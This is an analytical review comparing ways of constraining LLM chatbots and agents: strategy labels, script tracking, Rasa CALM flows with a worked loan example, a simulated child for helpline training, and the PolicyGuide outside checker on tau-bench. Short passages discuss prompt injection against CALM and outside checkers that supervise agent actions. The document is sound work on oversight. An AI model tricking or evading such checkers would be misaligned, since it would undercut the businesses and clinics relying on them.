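The evidence of an advantage over the rule-based chatbot is weaker for SSAG than for the full-script version. The full-script version was significantly better than the chatbot on five of seven ratings, while SSAG was significantly better only on empathy and usability. This doesn't show that SSAG is worse than the full-script version, because its estimated gains were mostly of similar size and might have been significant with a few more participants.

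The evidence on effectiveness is even weaker. Average motivation rose by 0.33 points over five days with the rule-based chatbot, 0.39 with the full-script version and 0.40 with SSAG. The paper's statistical model gives a rise of only 0.11 for the rule-based chatbot, and Sun and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. A chart shows daily steps rising with both language-model versions and falling with the rule-based chatbot until the fourth day, but they report no significance test for these differences. Five days with each chatbot is also too short to tell whether anyone formed a habit.

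Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much work SSAG saves the experts. They got the 37.5% figure by leaving out parts of a full script that the experts had already written. Experts who wrote only questions and advice from the start might write different questions and advice, because they would not have thought through the answers that lead from one question to the next.

Supervision may offset some of the work that SSAG saves, as with Therabot. If SSAG writes ten reflections per session and a clinic checks them all, the clinic will have read 1,180 reflections after 118 sessions, more than the 1,172 utterances that SSAG left out.

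### What the strategy label explains

SSAG can log the strategy it chose for every reply. Sun and colleagues say that this makes it easier to explain than a model that has only been prompted or fine-tuned. The logged label partly explains the reply, and an investigator can check this by replacing "reflection" with "question" and running the second call again. If the reply changes accordingly, the label helped cause it.

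But the label shows only the type of move, not why the model chose it. Suppose the clinic's chatbot uses SSAG and fails to ask about symptoms. The supervisor finds "reflection" in the log at each turn when the chatbot should have asked. She now knows the failure happened in the first call, and she can rerun that call with parts of the conversation removed. The label also doesn't show whether a particular reflection was good.

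It is hard even to tell when a label is wrong. Before Study 2, Sun and colleagues tested how often models predict the strategy that a human counsellor used next in two collections of MI transcripts. GPT-4 matched the counsellor 50.0% of the time in the collection with one strategy per turn and 33.6% in the one that allowed several. A fine-tuned GPT-4o reached 63.6% and 47.2%. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because more than one strategy often fits. They are probably right, but the test is then weak evidence of how often the model picks a strategy that doesn't fit. Clinicians would have to mark the unacceptable strategies at each turn to measure that.

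Labels are more useful across many sessions, because a clinic could search thousands of logs for sessions with advice in the first two turns or no questions at all. It would also need a second classifier to check that replies match their labels, since SSAG doesn't guarantee that they do.

### Letting the model track its place in a script

SSAG records the type of each move but not how far the session has progressed. In *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents* (Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller, 2024), the model tracks its place in a script that experts write in ordinary language and divide into sections. Each section lists several tasks and the sections that may follow.

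The sample script has eight sections and is adapted from a stress-prevention chatbot that psychologists developed during the Covid pandemic. The program greets the patient, asks how they are, explores the problem, offers a choice of three CBT exercises, guides the patient through one of them and says goodbye. A section may take several turns, so the model can answer an unexpected question before it returns to its tasks.

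At every turn, the program decides whether the current section is complete, picks the next section if it is, and writes the reply. In one version, a single model call does all this and records its decision in a note that the patient can't see. In the other, an assessor call judges whether the section is complete, a dispatcher call chooses the next one, and a third call writes the reply.

The researchers generated 50 conversations with each version, using GPT-4o mini for the program and for simulated patients based on five case descriptions. GPT-4o judged whether sections were complete and transitions were coherent.

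| Measure | One call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Completed sections that the judge accepted as complete | 45.5% | 35.7% |
| Coherent replies after a change of section | 96.9% | 87.6% |
| Changes of section that the script allowed | 86.8% | 94.2% |
| Average time per turn | 2.8 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The script is text that a model interprets, although the paper calls it a deterministic component. With nearly six changes of section per conversation, the figures imply about 39 forbidden jumps in 50 conversations for the first version and 17 for the second. A few lines of code could have prevented them all by rejecting any section that the script does not list as a possible next section.

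It is less clear whether that would have been an improvement. More than 80% of the forbidden jumps went from the choice of exercises straight to the goodbye, usually because the patient had rejected all the exercises or asked to stop. The script had no branch for these patients, so a program that enforced it would have kept offering them exercises until the experts noticed and added one. The models broke the rule sensibly here, but a clinic can't count on them to do so when a rule protects the patient.

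The low figures in the first row are harder to interpret. The judge marked the program down, for example, when it did not wait for the patient to confirm its summary of the problem. Wasenmüller and colleagues read the disputed cases and found no clear failures, only slightly loose adherence for the sake of a fluent conversation. Either the judge was too strict or the program moved on too early, and the study can't show which. At the clinic, "slightly loose" could mean the program left the section on symptoms after the patient changed the subject.

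A supervisor can still learn more from the log of sections than from SSAG's labels. She can see that the program marked the section on symptoms complete at turn 12 and check what the patient had said by then. Again, she can't see why the model treated that as sufficient. No human patient took part, and all three researchers have ties to Aury, a company that develops a mental-health chatbot.

Later developers have moved more of this tracking into code. The chatbot in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) follows the same general approach, but the model that writes the reply receives only the instructions for the current phase. The conversation can't move past the second phase until the program has identified the belief at the core of the user's distress. A separate model call judges the user's progress.

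*DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) divides a first CBT session into eleven stages. A controller outside the language model scores each client reply against the stage's goal and moves to the next stage when the score reaches 0.8. Part of the score measures similarity of meaning. On its own, this measure could accept "I don't know how I feel" as an answer to a question about mood, so a second part estimates whether the reply fulfils the goal. The controller also moves on when a stage reaches its maximum number of turns, which is three for the mood check, even if the client is still saying she doesn't know.

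DeepSAGE also chooses a strategy before it writes, from seven options such as "support" and "clarify". A small network learned to make this choice through rewards for relevant replies and for clients talking about themselves. The program measures that self-disclosure partly by counting words like "I" and mentions of family or work. Readers can see from the reward formula what training encouraged, which they can't see with SSAG. But the formula is a crude target, since a client who is getting worse may say "I" just as often. The evaluation relied mainly on simulated clients and measured stage completion with the same score the controller uses.

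### Whether the protocol belongs outside the model

In *Balancing Personalization and Protocol Fidelity*, a position paper for a March 2026 workshop, Devilee, Yu and colleagues argue that no protocol should exist only in a prompt, because a prompt can't enforce rules and may lose influence as the conversation grows. When the model drifts from the protocol, the drift is hard to notice because each reply can still look supportive. If the steps of a treatment build on one another, taking one too early can undo the treatment's effect or upset the client.

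Their example is Competitive Memory Training (COMET), a treatment for low self-esteem with seven phases. Clients first identify their negative beliefs about themselves, then strengthen positive memories, and only in the fifth phase apply these to situations that make them insecure. Devilee and colleagues want a program outside the model to control this on four levels:

| Level | What it settles | Example from COMET |
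|---|---|---|
| Role | What kind of system this is | The program delivers this treatment and has general rules for stopping |
| Phase | What the model may do now | In the first phase, it may summarise beliefs but not challenge them |
| State | When the next phase may begin | Insecurity-triggering situations come only after the client meets set criteria |
| Log | What the program records | Every decision and change of phase |

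They are right that code can enforce an order of phases and a prompt can't, but they report no experiment, so the size of the benefit is unknown. In Study 1, the chatbot with the whole tree in its prompt asked 96.42% of the experts' questions, only 2.4 percentage points less than the program that followed the tree in code. But those sessions were short and the volunteers were cooperative, while the argument about drift concerns long sessions. Researchers have measured how much an outside checker helps customer-service agents.

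Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Matters*, come closest to a test with people in counselling. They randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o for eight days. In the first, code kept track of 12 states of a self-help therapy. The second used the same prompts merged into one, and the third had no information about the therapy. Participants rated the first as more natural than the second (3.96 against 3.04 out of 5). The differences in trust, empathy, memory, satisfaction, off-topic replies and ease of use were not significant.

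This is some evidence against the worry that outside control must make a chatbot feel rigid. But the first chatbot also had a long-term memory and chose exercises to suit the user, so the benefit may not come from the states. Its messages also averaged 230 characters, compared with 409 for the other chatbot, and shorter messages alone could make it seem more natural. The trial did not measure whether users went through the therapy in the right order, which is Devilee and colleagues' main concern.

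Devilee and colleagues address the objection that an outside layer makes the system more complex. They argue that a generative model is already complex in ways nobody can inspect, and that the layer makes part of this complexity visible. They accept that strict limits can exclude good replies, and that following a protocol does not prove that the treatment works.

They say less about how the outside layer would detect that a client has met the criteria for the next phase. Code can check that a client has done an exercise three times, but not that a positive memory has become vivid enough to withstand an upsetting situation. In Elahimanesh and colleagues' chatbot, a language model decides whether the user has said enough for the state to change, and DeepSAGE relies on a learned score. The program then enforces the order of the phases but may still enter the next one too early. Control within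 a phase is also incomplete, because "do not challenge beliefs" would probably reach the model as an instruction in its prompt. An outside layer can at least withhold the instructions for later exercises, which makes the model less likely to start one too early.

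## Rasa CALM and a child-helpline simulator: rules decide, the model interprets and phrases

Code can enforce the order of a treatment, but another component must work out what the client has said. In CALM, a dialogue system from the chatbot-software company Rasa, a language model does this by translating each message into commands from a short list. Written rules then determine what happens next. Researchers in Delft used a similar division in a simulated child for training helpline counsellors, but their model also writes the child's replies.

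### From message to command

*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) presents CALM as a replacement for the intent classifier. The researchers argue that customers often describe a situation rather than a task, such as "I lost my wallet", which could call for blocking a card or replacing it. Most classifiers also read one message at a time, so they can't interpret "sadly" as an answer to "Are you traveling in economy class?"

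CALM's model reads the whole conversation and descriptions of the available tasks, then usually writes one to three commands. For "sadly", it writes SetSlot(economy_class, true), where a slot is a named place in the dialogue state that holds one fact. Other commands start or cancel a task, search a knowledge base, pass the customer to a person, or ask which of several tasks the customer meant.

Developers write each task as a flow, a list of steps that specifies which facts to collect, what to look up and where to branch. Ordinary code carries out the steps until it needs another message from the user. According to Rasa's *Dialogue Understanding*, the model's commands can only use existing flows and knowledge bases, so the model can't invent a procedure. Replies are templates unless developers choose otherwise.

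When a customer raises a new subject, the code puts the flow for it on top of a stack, runs it, and then returns to the interrupted flow. Ready-made flows called repair patterns handle corrections, cancellations and unclear requests. The author of a flow therefore only has to write the steps for a customer who answers every question in turn.

### A loan interview

Suppose a bank uses CALM to check whether customers may apply for a loan. Its rule is that repayments can't take up more than 35% of a customer's income after tax:

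(existing repayments + new instalment) ÷ monthly income ≤ 0.35

| Customer's message | Model's commands | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd like to borrow 12,000 for a car." | StartFlow(loan), SetSlot(amount, 12000) | Asks for monthly income after tax |
| "3,200" | SetSlot(income, 3200) | Asks about existing repayments |
| "400 a month. Could I pay it off early?" | SetSlot(repayments, 400), KnowledgeAnswer | Answers from the knowledge base, then asks for the number of months |
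| "24" | SetSlot(months, 24) | Applies the rule and asks whether to submit the application |
| "Wait, 3,200 is before tax. I get 2,500." | SetSlot(income, 2500) | Changes the income, applies the rule again and declines |

Without interest, the new instalment is 500, so total repayments are 900. That is 28% of an income of 3,200 but 36% of an income of 2,500. Rasa's *Conditions* explains that the correction pattern stores the changed value and the step the flow should return to. Because the calculation comes after the income question, the code runs the calculation again, without a separate branch for customers who change their income.

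The customer can't persuade the model to bypass the rule, because the model has no command that approves a loan. Bocklisch and colleagues say this design prevents users from overriding the business logic through prompt injection, in which a user types instructions to the model. Users can't override the rule this way, but a message that tricks the model into storing a false value can still change the result, because the rule tests the stored values.

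By default, users can also correct a slot only until the flow ends, because the program then clears the slots it collected, and Rasa's *Slots* notes that users can't correct empty slots. A customer who notices a mistake after submitting the application needs another flow or an employee to correct it.

### A correct rule applied to a wrong value

Suppose the customer answers the income question with "We bring home 3,200 between us", but she is applying alone and earns 1,900. If the model stores 3,200, the code will accept an application whose repayments would take 47% of her income. The bank can have CALM check a value's format and range or compare it with a list, but 3,200 would pass these checks because it is an ordinary income.

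This error is fairly easy to find because the log contains her message, the command, the stored value and the result of the rule. An investigator can replace 3,200 with 1,900 and see the decision change, so the log faithfully explains why the code accepted her, but not why the model ignored "between us".

The interview depends on four stored values. If the model misreads 2% of answers and the errors are independent, about 8 interviews in 100 will contain at least one wrong value, even though the rule runs correctly every time. Not all of these errors would change the decision, but some would cause the system to refuse customers who qualify.

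The program may also store a value without asking for it. According to Rasa's *Flow Steps*, a flow can't pass a question until the slot has a value, but it skips the question if the slot is already full, and the model can fill most slots at any point in the conversation. A customer who begins with "Debt has never been a problem for me" may therefore never be asked about existing repayments. At the clinic, an early "I feel fine" could fill the slot for symptoms in the same way. The clinic could use the ask_before_filling setting, which clears the slot and asks anyway, but this would annoy patients who have already answered.

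Rasa's force_slot_filling setting makes the program ignore every command except the one that fills the current slot. Rasa suggests it for questions that ask for feedback, where customers may mention any subject. If a clinic applied it to the question about symptoms, the program would also ignore a command to call the nurse when a patient mentioned suicide. Even without that setting, Rasa's default handover only sends users a message that the program can't help, so the clinic has to program the call to the nurse.

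Developers can save money by running an older classifier before the language model. By default, the program then doesn't call the language model if the classifier has already filled the requested slot (Rasa's *LLM Command Generators*). In Rasa's example of a mixed message, "yes. Oh what's my balance?", the program might register the yes and miss the question. At the clinic, the second half of such a message could be the important part.

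The bank can reduce misreadings by repeating each value back to the customer, as Woebot did with its classifier's readings. It can also prevent the model from setting some values, because Rasa lets developers mark a slot as "controlled", so that only code or a button can fill it. Existing repayments could come from the bank's records, and the slot that records whether the customer has proved her identity should certainly be controlled.

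The wording of the reply can introduce another error, because an optional component, the rephraser, has a language model adapt the template to the conversation. Bocklisch and colleagues warn that the new text may not keep the exact meaning. "You may apply for this loan" could become "Good news, you qualify for this loan", a promise the bank might have to honour. Developers can restrict the rephraser to certain messages, but Rasa's *Conversation Patterns* recommends leaving it on for the repair patterns, where a changed meaning could also do damage, for example when the program confirms a corrected income.

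### What Rasa tested

Bocklisch and colleagues, who all worked for Rasa, built a bank assistant twice, once with CALM and GPT-4 and once with an intent classifier. They tested both versions on 71 conversations about tasks such as transferring money and replacing a card.

| | CALM | Intent classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations passed | 95.8% | 47.9% |
| Lines of code and data | 1,169 | 1,713 |

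In the largest category, CALM passed all 24 conversations and the older design passed 22. Most of CALM's advantage came from the other 47 conversations, of which it passed 44 and the older design 12. The hard cases included corrections and requests that needed clarification. In one, a customer changes a transfer from $100 to $110 just before confirming it, and the program updates the amount and asks for confirmation again.

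The developers used the same 71 conversations as a guide while building both versions, so neither was tested on new conversations. They tried to put similar effort into each, but a team with more time could have added rules for the cases that the classifier version failed. More importantly, as Bocklisch and colleagues acknowledge, the tests covered different kinds of behaviour, not different ways of phrasing the same answer. The results therefore don't show how often the model would misread an answer like "between us", on which the loan decision depends.

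### A simulated child with beliefs and desires

De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch children's helpline, had over 700 volunteer counsellors in 2023 and trained more than 340 new ones that year. Trainees usually practise with a counsellor who plays a child, which takes a lot of staff time. *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) describes a simulated child that could take over this role. It is based on Lilobot, a rule-based chatbot that plays a child who is being bullied at school. The trainee should build rapport, clarify the child's story, set a goal for the conversation, work towards it and wrap up. If the trainee ignores this order, the child may leave.

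Belief-desire-intention (BDI) rules determine how the simulated child behaves. The child's beliefs are stored statements that can become stronger or weaker, such as "the trainee can be trusted". Its desires are possible goals, such as getting the trainee to call the school. An intention is what the child has committed to doing next, given its beliefs and desires. When the trainee asks "How does that make you feel?", a rule strengthens the child's belief that the trainee can be trusted, and the child may then admit that it is sad.

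A trainer can follow this in the log. If the simulated child opened up at turn six, the trainer can see which earlier question raised its trust, then check by lowering the stored trust and rerunning the turn. The explanation is faithful to the program's rules, but whether a real bullied nine-year-old would have reacted the same way depends on how well the experts wrote those rules.

The Delft team added a language model, Llama 3.2, in three places:

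1. Intent recognition. The program searches more than 2,000 labelled examples for those closest to the trainee's message. The model reads them and assigns the message to a category or returns "unknown".
2. Response generation. The BDI rules update the child's state and select a response that comes with four sample wordings. The original Lilobot displayed one of these at random. The model writes a new one in the same style.
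3. Bypass. If the category is "unknown", the model answers as the child without any sample wordings. The original Lilobot displayed a default sentence tied to the child's current desire, such as "I want you to call my school."

The bypass prevents replies that ignore what the trainee has just said, but it sends the model's answer directly to the trainee, so the trainee's message never reaches the rules that update the child's beliefs. Suppose a trainee writes, "You've carried this alone for months. That must be exhausting," and no category fits. The child may thank her warmly while its stored trust stays the same, then leave two turns later as if she had shown no empathy. If another trainee's advice to hit back matches no category, the rules will not react to that either. The log for such a turn can record that recognition failed, but it contains no belief or desire that explains the reply.

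Al Owayyed and colleagues nevertheless argue against letting the model control the simulated child's entire state, because language models aren't trained to convert a conversation into numerical beliefs, and small changes in a prompt's format can affect the result.

Because the child is simulated, a bad reply can't hurt a child in the conversation. It may waste a quarter of an hour or teach the trainee something wrong, which a trainer can correct afterwards. The same bypass would be much harder to defend for real clients, because it removes the rules from the messages that nobody foresaw. CALM's default is safer here because it answers small talk with a fixed sentence saying that it can't handle the request. Developers can switch on generated replies, but Rasa warns that these may stray outside the program's subject.

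### Testing the simulated child

In the first study, four people, none of them counsellors, compared the model with the original Lilobot. Three had studied or were studying computer science, and one was a medical undergraduate. Twelve trainee messages contained 14 categories to identify. The model found all 14, the rule-based version found 12 and the median human coder found 13. With so few categories, a model with a perfect score could still have a true error rate of nearly one in five.

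The four also rated 24 replies from 1 to 7. Generated replies averaged 6.30 and human-written ones 6.28. Al Owayyed and colleagues wanted to show that the generated replies were at worst negligibly inferior, meaning no more than a tenth of a standard deviation lower. They put the probability of this at 0.87 for the recognition of categories and 0.70 for the replies, which leaves a 30% chance that the replies are worse by more than that. The raters also agreed poorly, and most ratings were close to the maximum, where differences are hard to detect.

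In the second study, a within-subject experiment, each participant tried both versions. The researchers recruited 37 adults online with at least a bachelor's degree, showed them a short video about counselling and gave them 15 minutes with each simulated child, in random order. The language model needed 15 to 25 seconds to answer, so the researchers slowed the rule-based version to match. Participants rated each child on a scale from −3 to 3.

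| Rating | With language model | Rule-based | Probability that the language-model version is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.975 |
| Natural behaviour | 0.14 | −0.19 | 0.905 |
| Engagement | 2.01 | 1.84 | 0.845 |
| Attitude towards the child | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.988 |
| Overall experience | 0.46 | −0.02 | 0.991 |

Of the 37 participants, 26 preferred the version with the language model. Three participants complained that conversations with this version ended abruptly, compared with seven for the rule-based version. These complaints may not indicate a fault, because the simulated child is supposed to leave when a trainee handles the conversation badly.

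The evidence is weaker than it may appear from the last column. Before the experiment, the researchers announced a significance threshold of p < 0.05. At that threshold, human-like behaviour (p = 0.04) and attitude (p = 0.02) were significant, while natural behaviour (p = 0.18) and engagement (p = 0.29) were not. Correcting for four comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and no result would pass. The preference for the newer version is probably real, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

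The experiment also doesn't show whether practising with either simulated child makes someone a better counsellor. Participants were not helpline volunteers, and nobody tested what they had learned. A more likeable child could be worse for training if the bypass rewards trainees who skip a phase. The paper doesn't report how often replies came from the bypass. The researchers suggest testing the three components separately.

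### Rule engines and statecharts

The German company Kauz runs written rules before the language model. *Control in Hybrid Chatbots* (Rüdel and Leidner, 2023) describes how its rule engine parses a question, searches facts prepared by editors, and records how well they fit. If someone asks for chocolate with nuts and the facts include chocolate but no information about nuts, the engine marks the result as "supportive" rather than "conclusive". Kauz's customers choose whether the language model takes over whenever there is no conclusive answer or only when the engine finds nothing relevant.

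With the first setting, the question about nuts would go to the model, which would write an answer from the best-matching company documents. For a customer with an allergy, it would be safer to use the second setting and reply "We have no information about nuts." A business can write exact answers to its most important questions and leave the rare ones to the model. This saves work, but a wrong answer to a rare question can still do harm.

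Rüdel and Leidner argue that invented or false answers are unlikely, or have only minor consequences, if all the material comes from company documents, and that the typical worst case is an irrelevant answer. Their paper reports no measurements, and Rüdel is the founder and chief executive of Kauz. The false specialist titles in the Aesthetify case suggest otherwise, if the clinic's chatbot worked from accurate texts, as the clinic claimed.

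Statecharts are another way to write the rules. A statechart is a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to another. Unlike a dialogue tree, it can put states inside other states and run several parts in parallel. The bank could place all its loan questions inside one state called "interview" and draw a single arrow from it for customers who ask for an employee, whereas a tree would need a separate branch for each question. A parallel part could track whether the customer's identity is unchecked, pending or confirmed. With five questions and three identity states, the statechart would need eight states, while a plain diagram would need 15, one for each combination.

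In such a system, the language model can translate each message into an event, and the chart determines whether that event has any effect in the current state. A programmer can trace the chart's paths as in a dialogue tree, but as with CALM, tracing them doesn't show whether the model chose the right event.

### Writing and maintaining the rules

With CALM, developers don't have to collect example messages for each intent, and in Rasa's test it needed about a third fewer lines than the older design. They still need to write each flow's description carefully, because the model uses it to decide when to start the flow, and a vague description can start the wrong task. With hundreds of flows, a search selects those most similar to the latest message, and the model receives only these. The right flow was always among the top 20 in Rasa's tests, but a clinic would still want to use Rasa's setting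 that always includes a particular flow, at least for emergencies.

The Delft researchers say the language model reduces the work of writing training examples and varied replies, but people still have to design the BDI rules. Their system doesn't show how much work this saves, because it reused the 2,000 examples and the sample wordings from the original Lilobot.

Maintenance also makes an organisation dependent on its supplier. According to its project page, Rasa has put its open-source software into maintenance mode and directs users to CALM. Rasa's *Deprecated Components* lists an earlier version of the component that turns messages into commands, and the company will remove that version in its next major release. The bank might not need to edit its flows after such a change, but the new component could interpret customers differently. The bank would have to rerun old conversations and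 compare the stored values, as it would after replacing a classifier.

Developers may reasonably ask whether this design is worth the effort if a better model could follow the loan policy from a prompt. Ilagan and Ilagan (2026), in *A Constraint-Driven Conversational Architecture for Staged Task Interaction Using Large Language Models*, write that control by prompt degrades over several turns and that models skip stages. Newer models may well have these problems less often. They would also handle users whom a flow's designers forgot, such as the patients who rejected every exercise in Wasenmüller and colleagues' simulation.

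A better model, however, would add little to the eligibility rule. One line of code already applies the 35% limit every time, and if the bank lowers it to 30%, the change takes effect in all conversations at once. The bank can prove this to a regulator without estimating a failure rate. A better model is more useful for reading the customer's answers, where CALM's remaining errors are concentrated, and the bank can use one there while keeping the rule in code. The case for a written flow is weaker when nobody can state the rule precisely, as in counselling, where code can require a counsellor to reflect before giving advice but can't ensure that the reflection is good.

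Rasa now lets developers mix the two through a beta feature called autonomous steps, in which a flow hands control to an AI agent that chooses its own tools and questions. Other designers instead check such an agent's actions from outside. A bank could use an autonomous step to help customers compare loans and keep the eligibility rule in a written step after it. Developers can also write conditions that end the agent's part automatically. But the agent fills the slots that these conditions test, so if it misreads the customer, the step may end too early.

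## PolicyGuide: an outside checker for customer-service agents

An agent here is a language model that chooses its own actions and carries them out with tools. An airline's agent might have tools that look up a booking, cancel it or issue a refund, so a mistake can affect a customer's records as well as the replies she reads. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes an outside checker that gives such an agent the next step in the company's policy. The paper tests the checker on a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations.

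### The benchmark

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) created the original benchmark, *τ-bench*, at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and to know both amounts. The agent sees her messages, a written policy and its tools.

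Each task has only one correct outcome under the policy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with that outcome and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed. In this task, the only change to the database must be the return of the bottle, and the messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". This check is fast and objective, but it misses policy breaches that leave the database correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it issues the return without asking the customer to confirm it.

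*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers have tools of their own. If a customer's mobile data stops working because her simulated phone is in airplane mode, only she can switch that off, so the agent has to guide her to it. When the agent could operate the phone directly, success rates were 18 points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini. Much of the difficulty therefore came from working through another person, as a clinic's chatbot also must.

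### Success on every attempt

A customer gets little comfort from learning that the agent would have handled her request correctly on another try. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, which counts a task only if the agent would complete it in all of k attempts. If testers run each task n times and c of the runs succeed, they estimate it as

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

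where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four runs of a task. Its pass^1 is 3/4. The four runs form six pairs, of which three contain only successes, so its pass^2 is 3/6. Its pass^4 is zero because one run failed.

Without a checker, GPT 5.4 had a pass^1 of 0.800 on the 114 retail tasks that Kang and colleagues used. If it had an 80% chance of success on every task, its pass^4 would be 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The measured figure was 0.596, because some tasks are much harder than others. The published values of pass^1 to pass^4 allow only one breakdown:

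| Successful runs out of four | Tasks | Contribution to pass^1 | Contribution to pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| 3 | 19 | 14.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 114 | 91.25 (0.800 of 114) | 68 (0.596 of 114) |

If all the tasks had been equally difficult, about 47 would have succeeded every time, and probably none would have failed every time. The actual pattern is better for the shop, because it can find the five tasks that always failed by testing and give them to staff. The 41 tasks with mixed results are harder to manage, since an agent that passes one of them in a test may fail it with the next customer.

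These results would score 0.70 on the consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use. That is higher than pass^4 because the measure also gives full credit for the five tasks that always failed and a quarter credit for the 27 that succeeded once or three times.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from its prompt, its retail score fell by only 4.4 points, which suggests that it had mostly relied on common sense. Its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, because common sense doesn't supply airline rules such as baggage allowances. In 2025, GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the new telecom tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49%.

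Scores are now much higher. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated the benchmark into Japanese and also ran newer models on the English original with corrected scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 87.3% of airline tasks, 81.3% of retail tasks and 85.1% of telecom tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached 98.2% in telecom. These scores are averages over three attempts, so they don't measure how often a model completes the same task on every attempt.

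### From a policy to the next step

PolicyGuide starts with a graph that GPT 5.4 writes from the company's policy before any customer arrives. Each node names an action, who must take it and the condition for treating it as done. The airline's graph has 158 nodes. A program checks, among other things, that every node is reachable and that the graph contains an authorisation step for each tool that changes records. Kang and colleagues also compared the graphs with the written policies, but did not edit the graphs.

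During a conversation, the system does the following each time the customer sends a message:

1. A second language model, the verifier, reads the policy, the graph, the conversation, the results of any lookups and the stored position of each open request.
2. It moves forward through the graph from that position until it reaches a step whose condition is not yet met.
3. It writes an instruction for that step, which the program gives to the agent before the agent replies.
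4. Ordinary code saves the new position, rejects nodes that don't exist and updates the list of record-changing tools the agent may use.

In one example, a customer asks for a seat on flight HAT136 from New York to Los Angeles, and the agent immediately tries to book it. PolicyGuide tells the agent to ask for her user ID and then load her profile. Over the following turns, the agent collects the trip details, searches for the flight, sorts out payment, baggage and insurance, and asks her to confirm a summary. PolicyGuide authorises the booking only after these steps. On the next turn, it checks that the booking went through.

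The verifier can take the customer's word for what she wants and agrees to, but facts that affect her eligibility, such as gold membership, have to come from a lookup. Unlike a flow engine such as CALM, PolicyGuide leaves the agent to carry out the steps and write the replies.

### Results with GPT 5.4

Kang and colleagues used GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier and ran every task four times. They also tested PolicyGuard, their earlier design, in which a language model reads the conversation only when the agent tries to change a record.

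| Pass^4 | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Telecom (114 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0.460 | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.580 | 0.605 | 0.202 |
| PolicyGuide | 0.620 | 0.614 | 0.614 |
| Gain of PolicyGuide over no checker (95% interval) | 0.160 (0.020 to 0.300) | 0.018 (−0.070 to 0.105) | 0.421 (0.316 to 0.526) |

In retail, PolicyGuide raised the number of tasks that succeeded every time from 68 to 70, a difference that could easily be chance. In telecom, it raised the number from 22 to 70. On airline tasks, PolicyGuide clearly did better than no checker, but its lead over PolicyGuard was not significant.

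Kang and colleagues attribute this pattern to how often each policy prescribes a sequence of steps. They classified every requirement in the three policies and found that 54% of the telecom requirements prescribe a sequence, compared with about 4% in the other two. A shop's agent can check an order's status, the payment method and the customer's consent in any sequence before it changes the order. A telecom agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try and check the result before it moves on. It may do all this without changing a record, in which case PolicyGuard never runs.

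They also prove that even a perfect checker that can block actions can guarantee a correct procedure only if it runs before every possible first breach. A later check may prevent further damage but can't undo the breach. At the clinic, a check that runs only when the chatbot closes a case would come too late if the chatbot had already told a patient to restart her tablets.

The telecom result may be partly due to an unusually weak baseline. Without a checker, GPT 5.4 completed only 38.4% of these tasks on a single attempt, yet *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price* reports that the model set a record on the benchmark's telecom tasks. Different prompts or reasoning settings could explain the gap. If so, part of PolicyGuide's gain came from compensating for a poor set-up, and a company with a better set-up would gain less.

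The benefit also varied with the model. On airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a pass^4 of 0.720 without a checker, higher than GPT 5.4 had with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard each raised Sonnet's score to 0.780. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more from PolicyGuide, rising from 0.480 to 0.680. A company might therefore gain more by changing its model than by adding a checker, at least for an airline's policy.

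### Why the graph alone was not enough

PolicyGuide adds both a graph and an outside verifier, so Kang and colleagues used 40 telecom and 40 retail tasks to test versions that lacked one of them.

| Pass^4 | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0.250 | 0.575 |
| Graph in the agent's own prompt, no verifier | 0.325 | 0.350 |
| Verifier with the written policy, no graph | 0.350 | 0.575 |
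| PolicyGuide | 0.675 | 0.725 |

The difference was greatest in the 19 telecom tasks where the agent had to make a change that the policy allowed. Each of the first three versions completed only one of these tasks on all four attempts, while PolicyGuide did so for 13. The verifier without a graph ran at the same points in the conversation as the full system and also sent instructions to the agent, so extra model calls alone don't explain the improvement.

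In retail, putting the graph in the agent's prompt made it much less reliable, and the long graph may have distracted it from a fairly simple policy. These results support Devilee and colleagues' argument about therapy that a protocol should not exist only in a prompt. But they come from a single model and a small set of tasks, and a therapist's protocol has conditions harder to judge than whether a customer has restarted her phone.

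The verifier is slow. In retail, the average simulated conversation took 194 seconds with PolicyGuide and 35 seconds without it. If the verifier accounts for all the extra time, each of its seven or so calls took about 21 seconds, during which a customer would wait for a reply.

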